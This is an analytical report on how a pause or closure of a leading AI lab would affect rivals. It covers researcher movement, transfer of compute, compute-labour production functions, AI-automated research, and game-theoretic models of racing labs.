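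Anthropic's high ratio of 22 mostly reflects the company's rapid growth. Nolan reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. At those growth rates, the hiring ratios imply that about 7% of Anthropic's staff and 21% of OpenAI's left in a year, which is fairly close to the estimates in the table.

Zeki found that of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. The other 40% or so went to smaller firms, founded companies or left the field. DeepMind's leavers are the best available guide to what a closing lab's staff might do, but they left by choice, often with another job arranged. People who lost their jobs at the same time as hundreds of colleagues might have to accept worse offers.

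SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio with DeepMind was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025). If Anthropic closed, some of its researchers would have to return to an employer they had already left or leave the field.

Labs still hire most of their people from elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer, an industry newsletter, lists Anthropic's main sources of hires as Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks. It has a similar list for OpenAI, and neither company appears on the other's list. But a few people can carry a lot of knowledge, so even a small flow between the two labs could be important.

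### What a researcher can take along

A researcher who changes labs remembers which methods worked and which failed, and has a sense of which experiments are worth running. Knowing what failed is especially useful to a rival because labs seldom publish their failures. The weights, code, training data, experiment records and unreleased models stay behind, as do the routines that let hundreds of people work on one training run.

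The cases suggest that a lab with either the knowledge or the equipment can acquire the other, though not equally fast. Anthropic's founders had the knowledge and spent more than two years building the rest. xAI had the equipment and replaced enough people to prepare a new model in a few months. But Musk intended that model to compete with ones other labs had already released, so xAI's case is weak evidence about whether it could lead.

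Research on other professions shows how much a person's performance depends on the employer. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed star Wall Street analysts who changed firms. On average, their performance fell immediately and remained lower for at least five years. The drop was largest among those who went to a weaker firm or moved without colleagues. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years, and those who joined a stronger firm showed no significant decline.

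Stock analysis differs from training models, but the comparison is useful because nearly all the researchers released by a leading lab would move to a lab with weaker models and tools. Shazeer and Weng both moved to stronger organisations, so their quick returns may be a poor guide to what would happen after a leading lab closed. Companies could reduce the loss by hiring whole teams, as Google did with part of Windsurf.

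*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) provides similar evidence from American inventors who lost a collaborator to an early death. Eight years later, the survivors' patent output, weighted by citations, was 15% below that of comparable inventors. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams, whose members had grown more productive together over the years. If a lab closes and its teams scatter, some of that productivity is lost instead of moving to a rival.

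Displaced researchers can still contribute a great deal to the places that receive them. After the Nazi government drove Jewish chemists out of Germany, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the refugees' fields, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014). The refugees mainly attracted new researchers to those fields and did not make established inventors more productive. That effect took years, whereas the leading AI labs are only a few weeks or months apart.

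The harm to an institution that loses senior people may also be slow to appear. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises research on 221 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. When unusually many tenured professors had left a university four to six years before a class graduated, about 13% fewer of its students founded AI companies. A lab that loses its senior researchers might likewise keep releasing models for a year or two before the lack of their guidance and training shows.

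### Contracts and shares

Most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California, where almost all non-compete agreements are void and employees can usually leave without notice. DeepMind's researchers in London have less freedom, because English courts enforce non-compete agreements they consider reasonable. DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff on full pay for up to a year while barring them from joining a rival. A year is longer than most frontier models have kept their lead.

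California lets researchers take their skills to a competitor, but not their employer's trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued an engineer it accused of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. If a company closed, it might have no one left who was willing to bring such a case, although whoever bought its assets could.

Money keeps researchers at a lab more effectively than contracts do. Labs pay partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees receive them only after staying for a set time. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the most sought-after researchers have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and favourable vesting schedules. Shares keep vesting during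 a pause, so employees still have a reason to stay as long as they expect the shares to be worth something, but they lose that reason immediately if the lab closes.

### Researchers who object to the work

Some people leave a lab because they no longer want anyone to build more capable systems in this way. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He left the AI industry, according to Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'*. The article also mentions that the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic in February to write and study poetry.

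NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists four earlier objectors who left OpenAI in 2024, including Sutskever, who founded a new lab, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project. Another, Jan Leike, had criticised OpenAI for putting products ahead of safety, and he joined Anthropic. Leike is the only one of the six people from 2024 and 2026 known to have moved directly to another leading developer. The list is too short and too dependent on press attention to give a reliable percentage, and Leike went to the lab that objectors regarded as more careful.

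Most people with such worries stay where they are. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his warning while keeping their jobs. More than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* but continued to work for the companies whose speed they criticised. Signing a petition therefore doesn't show that someone would refuse a job at a rival.

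If objectors do join a rival, they could change how it behaves. Curi describes researchers at OpenAI who say they helped push the company towards supporting regulation, and quotes an OpenAI investor's view that AI companies must prioritise safety to keep their best scientists. A company that hired several hundred people from Anthropic would gain their skills but might find it harder to ignore their opinions. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which suggests that such influence has limits.

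### How many people each kind of withdrawal would release

Rivals would gain few people during a year's pause if departures stayed at their usual rate. About 11% of Anthropic's staff would leave, and if they joined competitors in the same proportions as people who leave DeepMind, Anthropic's largest competitors would receive about 6% of its original workforce. If OpenAI paused instead, the figure would be about 11%. A long pause would probably raise these numbers, because many researchers want to work on the newest models. Moving them to safety research might keep some, but the rest could join a rival within days.

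A company that stops releasing models but still develops them would keep its research jobs, though it might lose people who want others to see their work. Departures from DeepMind rose as it tightened its rules on publishing papers, and Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have made the lab less attractive. Frustration over Google's position in the AI race and high offers from competitors also contributed, so the effect of secrecy alone is uncertain.

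A sale can keep the team together with the code and data it already knows. That avoids most of the losses that Wall Street's analysts suffered, at least until team members get better offers.

After a closure, about 60% of the researchers might join the largest competitors, based on the same DeepMind proportions. They would probably arrive too late to shorten the standstill much, because a rival seven weeks behind might catch up in about eight weeks, while the fastest team in the table above took four months to release a product. The new staff could do more to speed up the slower progress that might follow, if the rival had enough chips for their experiments.

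The reason for the closure also affects how many researchers would join a rival. If a lab ran out of money, few of its researchers would object to doing the same work elsewhere. If it closed because its leaders concluded that nobody should build the next model, the employees who agreed would be the least likely to help a rival build it.

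## Whether computing power or ideas limits the replacement

A closure frees chips as well as researchers. A rival that rents the chips gains something even if it hires nobody, but how much faster it moves depends on whether it was short of computing power or ideas. A lab with a long queue of promising experiments can run more of them at once, while a lab short of good ideas would mostly use the extra chips for experiments it had already decided were not worth running.

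### How chips and researchers combine

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution. If *K* is a lab's research compute and *L* is the labour of its researchers, the lab's research effort is:

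*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ reflects the importance of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough chips can make up for a shortage of researchers. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so a lab that adds chips but no researchers can speed up its research only up to a limit. When σ is 0, the scarcer input alone determines the pace of research.

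At exactly 1 the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). With γ at one half, effort then rises with the square root of compute, which is the rule in Gan's models. A rival that takes over a third more compute and hires nobody moves √(4/3) = 1.155 times as fast, or about 15% faster. Other elasticities give these results, if the rival starts with chips and researchers in balance:

| Elasticity | Speed with a third more compute | Speed with ten times the compute |
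|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 16% faster | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 15% faster | 3.2 times |
| 0.61 | 15% faster | 2.1 times |
| 0.1 | 7% faster | 1.1 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If a rival gets a third more chips, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is close to zero. Even near zero, a rival short of chips rather than researchers would speed up by as much as 33%. A rival that also hires a third more researchers becomes 33% faster whatever the elasticity. These figures leave out duplicated work, which Whitfill and Wu represent by raising *F* to a power of 1 or less.

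### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If labs responded by buying far more compute per employee, they presumably found it a good replacement for labour. This reasoning gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes.

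But models also grew, and experiments near the frontier need more compute when the models are larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run instead of its raw compute. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

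The second version also limits what a rival can do with inherited chips. If the rival uses a third more compute to train models that each need a third more compute, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. The extra scale gives it a stronger model, but it doesn't find better methods any sooner.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years.

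Researchers' descriptions of their work suggest that both computing power and ideas limit progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading labs. They imagined that every colleague had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. With this 900-fold increase in labour, they expected progress to be two to 20 times faster. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

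If compute and labour have equal weight and nobody duplicates work, those answers correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93. This range is only converted from the guesses of five people, whom the interviewers found through their own contacts in March 2024, but it agrees with the values economic modellers choose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. It takes the 0.61 from an earlier model by Epoch AI and applies it to substitution among research tasks, so the figure isn't a new measurement of how well chips replace people.

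### What labs use their research compute for

The final training run of a released model is a small part of the cost of developing it. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only 9.6% of that went to such runs (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest paid for experiments, machine-written training data and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI estimated the total from documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

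A follower should be able to skip many experiments because the leader has already found out what works, so final training runs should take a larger share of its research compute spending. Denain and Wu tested this on two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which fits the theory, but 12.3% at Z.ai, which is close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would also be about 12%, though Denain and Wu think this understates it.

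Even the two companies well behind the frontier spent most of their research compute on something other than final training runs. They would have had little reason to do this if copying the leader had made experiments largely unnecessary. Three companies are too few to be conclusive, but a rival that takes first place after a withdrawal would probably need to explore at least as much as before, and it could use the leader's chips for that work.

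### Ideas that work better with more chips

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. An earlier study estimated that they reduced the compute needed for language models by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this reduction by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed at small scale by less than a factor of ten.

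The transformer became more valuable as compute grew. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the older design it replaced, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the difference is a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind published in 2022, adds a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times and attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

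If this is right, a rival that inherits chips also gets more out of methods it already knows. The limits set by computing power and ideas are then partly linked, since the same idea can help a large lab much more than a small one. Large labs are also more likely to discover ideas that help only at scale, because these can look unimpressive in small tests. If one of the few labs able to run large tests withdraws, some of these ideas might go unnoticed for longer.

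Rivals could adopt both big improvements because Google and DeepMind published them. If the leader had kept an equally important method secret, a rival would have to rediscover it or hire someone who knew it, however many chips the rival had.

The extrapolation is long, however, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The results are also sensitive to small errors in the estimated trends. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so important ideas have continued to appear.

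### Who would get the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs used at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Lab | Compute, millions of H100s | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
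| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own data centres |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If either closed, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the other companies that supply it would have data centre capacity to rent to others. Google also competes with both developers, so it could give the chips it got back to DeepMind. If DeepMind closed, Google would decide whether rival developers got any of the chips DeepMind had used.

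Other bidders would compete for them too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, which came to roughly 16 million H100s in operation. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI's gain would depend heavily on how much of the freed capacity it could secure:

| What OpenAI obtains | Growth in its compute | Gain in speed under the square-root rule |
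|---|---|---|
| A share in proportion to its existing compute (12%) | 8% | 4% |
| Half of Anthropic's compute | 34% | 16% |
| All of Anthropic's compute | 68% | 30% |

A close rival that had relied on the leader for a fifth of its progress would need a 25% speedup to keep its former pace. Under the square-root rule, that takes 56% more compute, so OpenAI would need about four-fifths of Anthropic's chips, or fewer if it also hired some of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic would gain more if OpenAI withdrew, because Anthropic was smaller, and half of OpenAI's compute would have made it 32% faster.

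Labs' compute grows so quickly that any chips gained from a departing rival would soon be small compared with normal expansion. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, half of Anthropic's chips would equal about two and a half months of OpenAI's own growth. The advantage would last longer if OpenAI also took over Anthropic's orders for future chips.

The leader's customers would need chips as well. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products. If Anthropic divided its compute in the same way, and OpenAI took half of its chips but all of its customers, OpenAI would have none of those chips left over for research. The customers would bring revenue to buy more chips later, but the immediate demand can be large. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold when it had planned for tenfold, according to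 Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

### How quickly chips can change hands

The best example of a transfer is Anthropic's deal to relieve this shortage. On 6 May 2026 it agreed to rent from SpaceX all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The companies expected the capacity to be available within the month. Epoch AI assumes, without direct observation, that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. The Decoder reported that Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits as part of the deal, so at least some of the new capacity went to them and not to research.

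Building computing capacity takes longer than renting it. xAI took about 122 days to assemble the first 100,000 chips at the same site, a pace that The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026) calls unusually fast.

A withdrawing developer's chips are harder for a rival to take over if the rival uses a different kind. Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single Indiana campus made up about two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rents Google's chips, while OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's. Engineers have to adapt and test training software for each design. OpenAI may have done part of this work already, since it has signed contracts with Amazon and Google.

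Even one supplier's chips don't always work well together. The trade publication Capacity reported that Colossus 1 contains three Nvidia models, the H100, H200 and GB200. SpaceX ran into slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A tenant that uses the site separately from other data centres avoids much of that problem but can't simply add the chips to one enormous training run.

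Contracts can delay a transfer by months. In May, Musk said that the Colossus agreement was a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX might need the chips back (CNA, *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). The companies later changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) interprets Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that notice could be given on two agreements from January and March 2027, so they could end in April and May. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month.

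A lab that only paused could therefore keep its chips from rivals, but at enormous expense. If it stopped development for long and its revenue fell, it would have a strong reason to sublet them. If the lab closed, its landlords and creditors would presumably want new tenants quickly.

Even if a rival got the chips within a month, it would still have to train a model on them. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, lasted between 90 and 165 days. A rival seven weeks behind would probably have caught up before a run that long finished. It could use the chips sooner for experiments, or to finish a model already in training, but most of the benefit would come after it had caught up.

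### xAI and Meta

xAI bought its way close to the frontier, almost matching OpenAI's o3 within about two years of its founding. It had raised billions of dollars and built one of the largest AI data centres in the world in a few months. The cost was high even by the industry's standards, with a loss of $6.36 billion in 2025, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026).

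But xAI also had experienced researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI on its founding team, and it could use methods that others had already shown to work. Its compute also didn't put it in the lead. By May 2026, SpaceX was renting spare capacity to Anthropic, whose models were better.

Meta ran into trouble despite having plenty of chips. At the end of 2025 it owned computing power equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI rented, though it used much of this to select posts and advertisements. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta also drew criticism for entering a specially tuned version in a popular leaderboard, and it postponed the largest model in the series. It then set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired researchers from its competitors for very large sums, and released Muse Spark in April 2026.

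Meta's new team needed about a year to produce a successor, Muse Spark, even with chips, money and an existing organisation. Muse Spark did not bring Meta level with the leaders. In May, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Moonshot, a far smaller company with restricted access to advanced chips, matched GPT-5.3 Codex before Meta did.

Meta changed its staff, its management and how it divided its chips at about the same time, so it is unclear which change contributed most to its partial recovery. But the xAI and Meta cases both fit a production function with an elasticity of substitution below 1. xAI gained a great deal from chips because it started with almost none and had people who could use them. Meta already had chips, but not enough to make up for whatever its Llama team lacked.

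OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in a better position than either company was. Each has recently trained leading models, so probably has a team that could use more chips well. Meta's difficulties would matter more if two leaders withdrew and companies further back had to replace them.

### AI systems that do research

When AI systems do research, a lab can use the chips it takes over to run more copies of its best model as well as more experiments, so the chips add labour too. Suppose that a rival adds a third more compute, divided evenly between the two uses, and that compute and labour have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1. If people do all the work, the rival's research speeds up by 15%. If AI does half of it, labour also grows by a sixth and the speedup is 25%. If AI does all of it, the speedup is 33%.

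Anthropic's measurements suggest this shift is under way. In March 2026 the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, although Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

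In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the starting result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% of it after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

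Faster work on these tasks has not yet clearly sped up overall progress. IFP, an American think tank, noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but that Epoch's independent index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. One possible explanation is that extra labour speeds up research only slightly without more experiments. Under the production function, quadrupling labour while experiments stay the same makes research about 70% faster at an elasticity of 0.61 but only 8% faster at 0.1. An 8% change would be very hard to see in the index. Staff may also have overestimated their gains, or the improvements may take months to reach a released model.

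Tadepalli asks whether automated research could accelerate without any new chips or people. In his model, this requires AI to both take over research tasks and increase the work it does per chip quickly enough. For the second condition, he divides the annual growth in efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by the growth in research staff, 0.86, and gets 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding figure for taking over tasks is 3.45. When he varies the inputs across the published estimates, both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. He says this is not the probability that such an acceleration will happen.

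His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu include it in theirs. They find that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, the acceleration would stop unless new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible. In that case, additional AI labour would have to wait for the same chips, and the chips that a withdrawing leader released would be especially valuable.

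Automation also makes a leader's early access to its own unreleased models more valuable. Anthropic's program-speeding test gives a rough idea of how much a short lag could matter. If the speedup had grown from three times to 52 times at a constant percentage rate over those eleven months, a model two months behind Mythos Preview would have reached about 31 times. A rival with such a model could take over the leader's chips and still get less research from each chip until its own models improved.

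## Whether rivals slow down when the leader does

A company decides how fast to develop AI partly by watching its competitors, so the leader's withdrawal could change the pace of all the others. The estimates of catch-up time, and of what a rival could do with a leader's chips, assume instead that the rival keeps trying as hard as before.

If the leader left, its rivals might slow down or speed up. According to the pacesetter hypothesis, the leader sets the speed for the whole industry. Its launches push competitors to match them quickly, and its spending helps persuade their investors to pay for more chips. Without the leader, competitors could test their models for longer, launch them later and order less compute. The opposing hypothesis is that they would have more to gain from speed, because the leader's customers would need another supplier and first place would be vacant.

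A company can slow down more easily than it can speed up. It can postpone a launch or cut research whenever it likes, but to go much faster it needs more chips or people. It could move chips from serving customers to research, but if research speed rises with the square root of compute, raising research's share of compute from 50% to 60% would make research only about 10% faster. It would also leave fewer chips for customers just when the leader's customers were looking for a new supplier.

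### Gan's contest for a prize

In Gan's model of racing labs, rivals can respond in either direction. Three equal labs are working towards an AI that surpasses human scientists. Each chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research and keeps to that share for the whole period. A larger share brings forward the lab's arrival date, *T*, but adds to the danger of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each lab tries to maximise:

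payoff = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the total danger that all the labs create together. The next one reduces the value of a late arrival by *r*, which is 0.25% a month. *B* is the stake, the value a surviving lab has whether or not it wins. Π is a commercial prize that only one lab gets, and *p* is the lab's chance of getting it. For lab *n*, that chance is:

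*p*ₙ = e^(−κ*T*ₙ) / (e^(−κ*T*₁) + e^(−κ*T*₂) + e^(−κ*T*₃))

The number κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan uses 0.075 a month, which makes a lab 2.5 times as likely to win as a rival that arrives a year later. Against two such rivals, its chance of winning is 55%, compared with a third when all three arrive together.

A lab that arrives a month earlier raises its payoff in two ways. It gains *r* because it waits less, and it improves its chance of winning the prize. As a fraction of the payoff, the second gain is:

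κ × Π*p*(1 − *p*) / (Π*p* + *B*)

When one lab slows down, every rival's *p* rises. If the prize is small compared with the stake, the denominator hardly changes, and the gain from hurrying grows with *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. The rivals therefore speed up as *p* rises towards one half, because a head start helps most in an even contest. If the prize is very large, the gain is close to κ(1 − *p*), which falls as a lab's chance of winning rises, so the rivals slow down. Among *N* equal labs, the response to a small slowdown by one of them changes sign when Π/*B* equals *N*(*N* − 2).

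With three labs, that threshold is 3. Gan assumes a prize exactly three times the stake, so the rivals in his model don't respond to a small slowdown. With four labs, the threshold is 8, and the same prize would give the rivals a reason to go faster. Predicting even the direction of the response therefore requires knowing how many companies are really in contention and how much more the winner will earn than the others.

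Rivals do slow down when one of the three labs cuts its research heavily. Gan calculates the rivals' research shares, and his formula for arrival dates then gives the months in the last column:

| Research share of the lab that slows | Research share of its rivals | Rivals arrive after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 50% | 18.0 months |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months |
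| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months |

When one lab almost stops, each rival's chance of the prize rises from a third to nearly a half. By Gan's equations, the total gain from arriving a month earlier falls only from 2.75% to about 2.5% of the payoff, yet the rivals cut their research by almost a third. Each lab slows down until the danger it would avoid by waiting another month no longer justifies the wait. In this range, even halving research reduces that danger by only about a sixth, so a small fall in the gain from arriving earlier leads to a large cut in research.

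A rival that puts 35% of its compute into research instead of 50% works about 16% more slowly at any given date and capability, and finishes two months later. The rivals' reaction causes the whole delay, because the labs in Gan's model start level. If the lab that stopped had been ahead, the time its rivals needed to catch up would add to the delay.

In the model, closing a lab has almost the same effect as a near-halt if each remaining lab stays as dangerous as it was. Gan also calculates a version in which the industry's total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each of two labs accounts for half of it instead of a third. The two labs then put only 11% of their compute into research and take 27.7 months, nearly ten months longer than three labs. He uses this version to isolate the effect of competition and doesn't claim that two labs would be as dangerous together as three,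 so the two-month figure is more natural for a real closure. With constant danger per lab, competitive pressure is highest with three labs, so if one of four closed, the other three would race slightly harder.

A leader that gave up capability research for safety research might even speed up its rivals if it published useful safety methods. In Gan's model, labs respond to extra safety partly by going faster. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, they raise their research share from 50% to 61% and arrive about a month sooner, although development would still be less dangerous than before.

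### What the model leaves out

In his main case, Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure he took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He then chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ gives that result, because labs would put more than half into research even without a prize to win. His figures are therefore of little use to a company that puts the danger near 10%, the level at which a firm in Grace's game would build regardless.

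The model also leaves out much of what makes a leader's exit attractive to its rivals. Revenue from customers doesn't enter the payoff, so a lab gains nothing by taking over the leader's business. Each lab's supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever happens, and labs learn nothing from one another. Each lab chooses its research share only once, and it can't delay that choice until it sees whether a competitor has stopped. Gan acknowledges that service revenue, visible leads and strategies that change over time could alter the results.

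### When a follower races and a leader waits

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each change speed at any moment, anywhere from a pause to full racing speed. A safety threshold advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk rises as the firm gets further ahead. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

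The firms always race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, either outcome can last because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. In that middle range, a leader's pause could spread if it changed what rivals expected.

Even in the pacing outcome, a firm that is behind always races. The leader goes a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if they aren't too far above the threshold. A rival that races to catch a stopped leader might therefore slow down once it catches up, so its speed before then doesn't show which hypothesis is right. The pacesetter effect on the delay could be absent at first and appear later.

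Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer a capability stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more reason each firm has to break an informal truce. A closure is easier to observe than a promise to train more slowly, so rivals might respond to it more.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, the industry devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed when more firms share it. If the leader shut down and all its chips went to the remaining firms, the model therefore implies that the industry would put less into speed than before, even though each remaining firm had more chips. This is a reason to doubt that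 OpenAI would use Anthropic's chips for research in the same proportion as its own. But more resources per firm always bring AGI closer in the model, so a rival that received extra chips while the number of competitors stayed the same would speed up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives the pacesetter hypothesis some support. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. If companies behaved this way, the closest rival would take more risks while it was behind and fewer after the leader withdrew. However, the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants, unlike companies,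 had no shareholders to answer to or data centres to pay for.

### How Google reacted to ChatGPT

Competitors can change their plans quickly when one company surges ahead, as Google did after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks. The company announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

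Google had developed the technology behind Bard before those 111 days began. It had presented LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, in 2021, and the first version of Bard ran on a smaller LaMDA model. ChatGPT evidently changed when Google decided to release a chatbot, but it can't have prompted the research behind Bard.

Google's deeper changes took longer. It merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and the combined lab released its first Gemini models on 6 December, just over a year after ChatGPT came out. Google already trained large language models and would surely have built another, so ChatGPT can explain only part of that effort. Google also didn't catch up with OpenAI quickly, since no company matched GPT-4 until Anthropic did in March 2024.

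Google's budget grew later still. Capital spending by its parent company, Alphabet, was about $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023, then rose to $52.5 billion in 2024. The 2023 total understates the reaction, because Alphabet was spending less on offices and more on computing equipment. Still, the large increase came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, by which time Google had other reasons to buy chips, including demand from its cloud customers.

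If companies slow down on the same schedule as they speed up, a leader's exit would affect launch dates within months and spending after about a year. A rival seven weeks behind would have caught up long before spending changed. The pacesetter effect would therefore slow progress after the standstill but hardly lengthen the standstill itself.

### How American labs reacted to DeepSeek-R1

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and said it planned to launch it around the end of January. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some releases, and on 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini. The release came 11 days after R1, but it matched the plan OpenAI had announced in December, so its timing doesn't show that OpenAI was reacting to DeepSeek.

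OpenAI's product choices are better evidence that it reacted to R1, which was free and showed its reasoning in full. OpenAI gave free users access to o3-mini, the first reasoning model it had offered them, and in early February it began showing a more detailed version of the model's reasoning. It could make such changes quickly because they required no new model.

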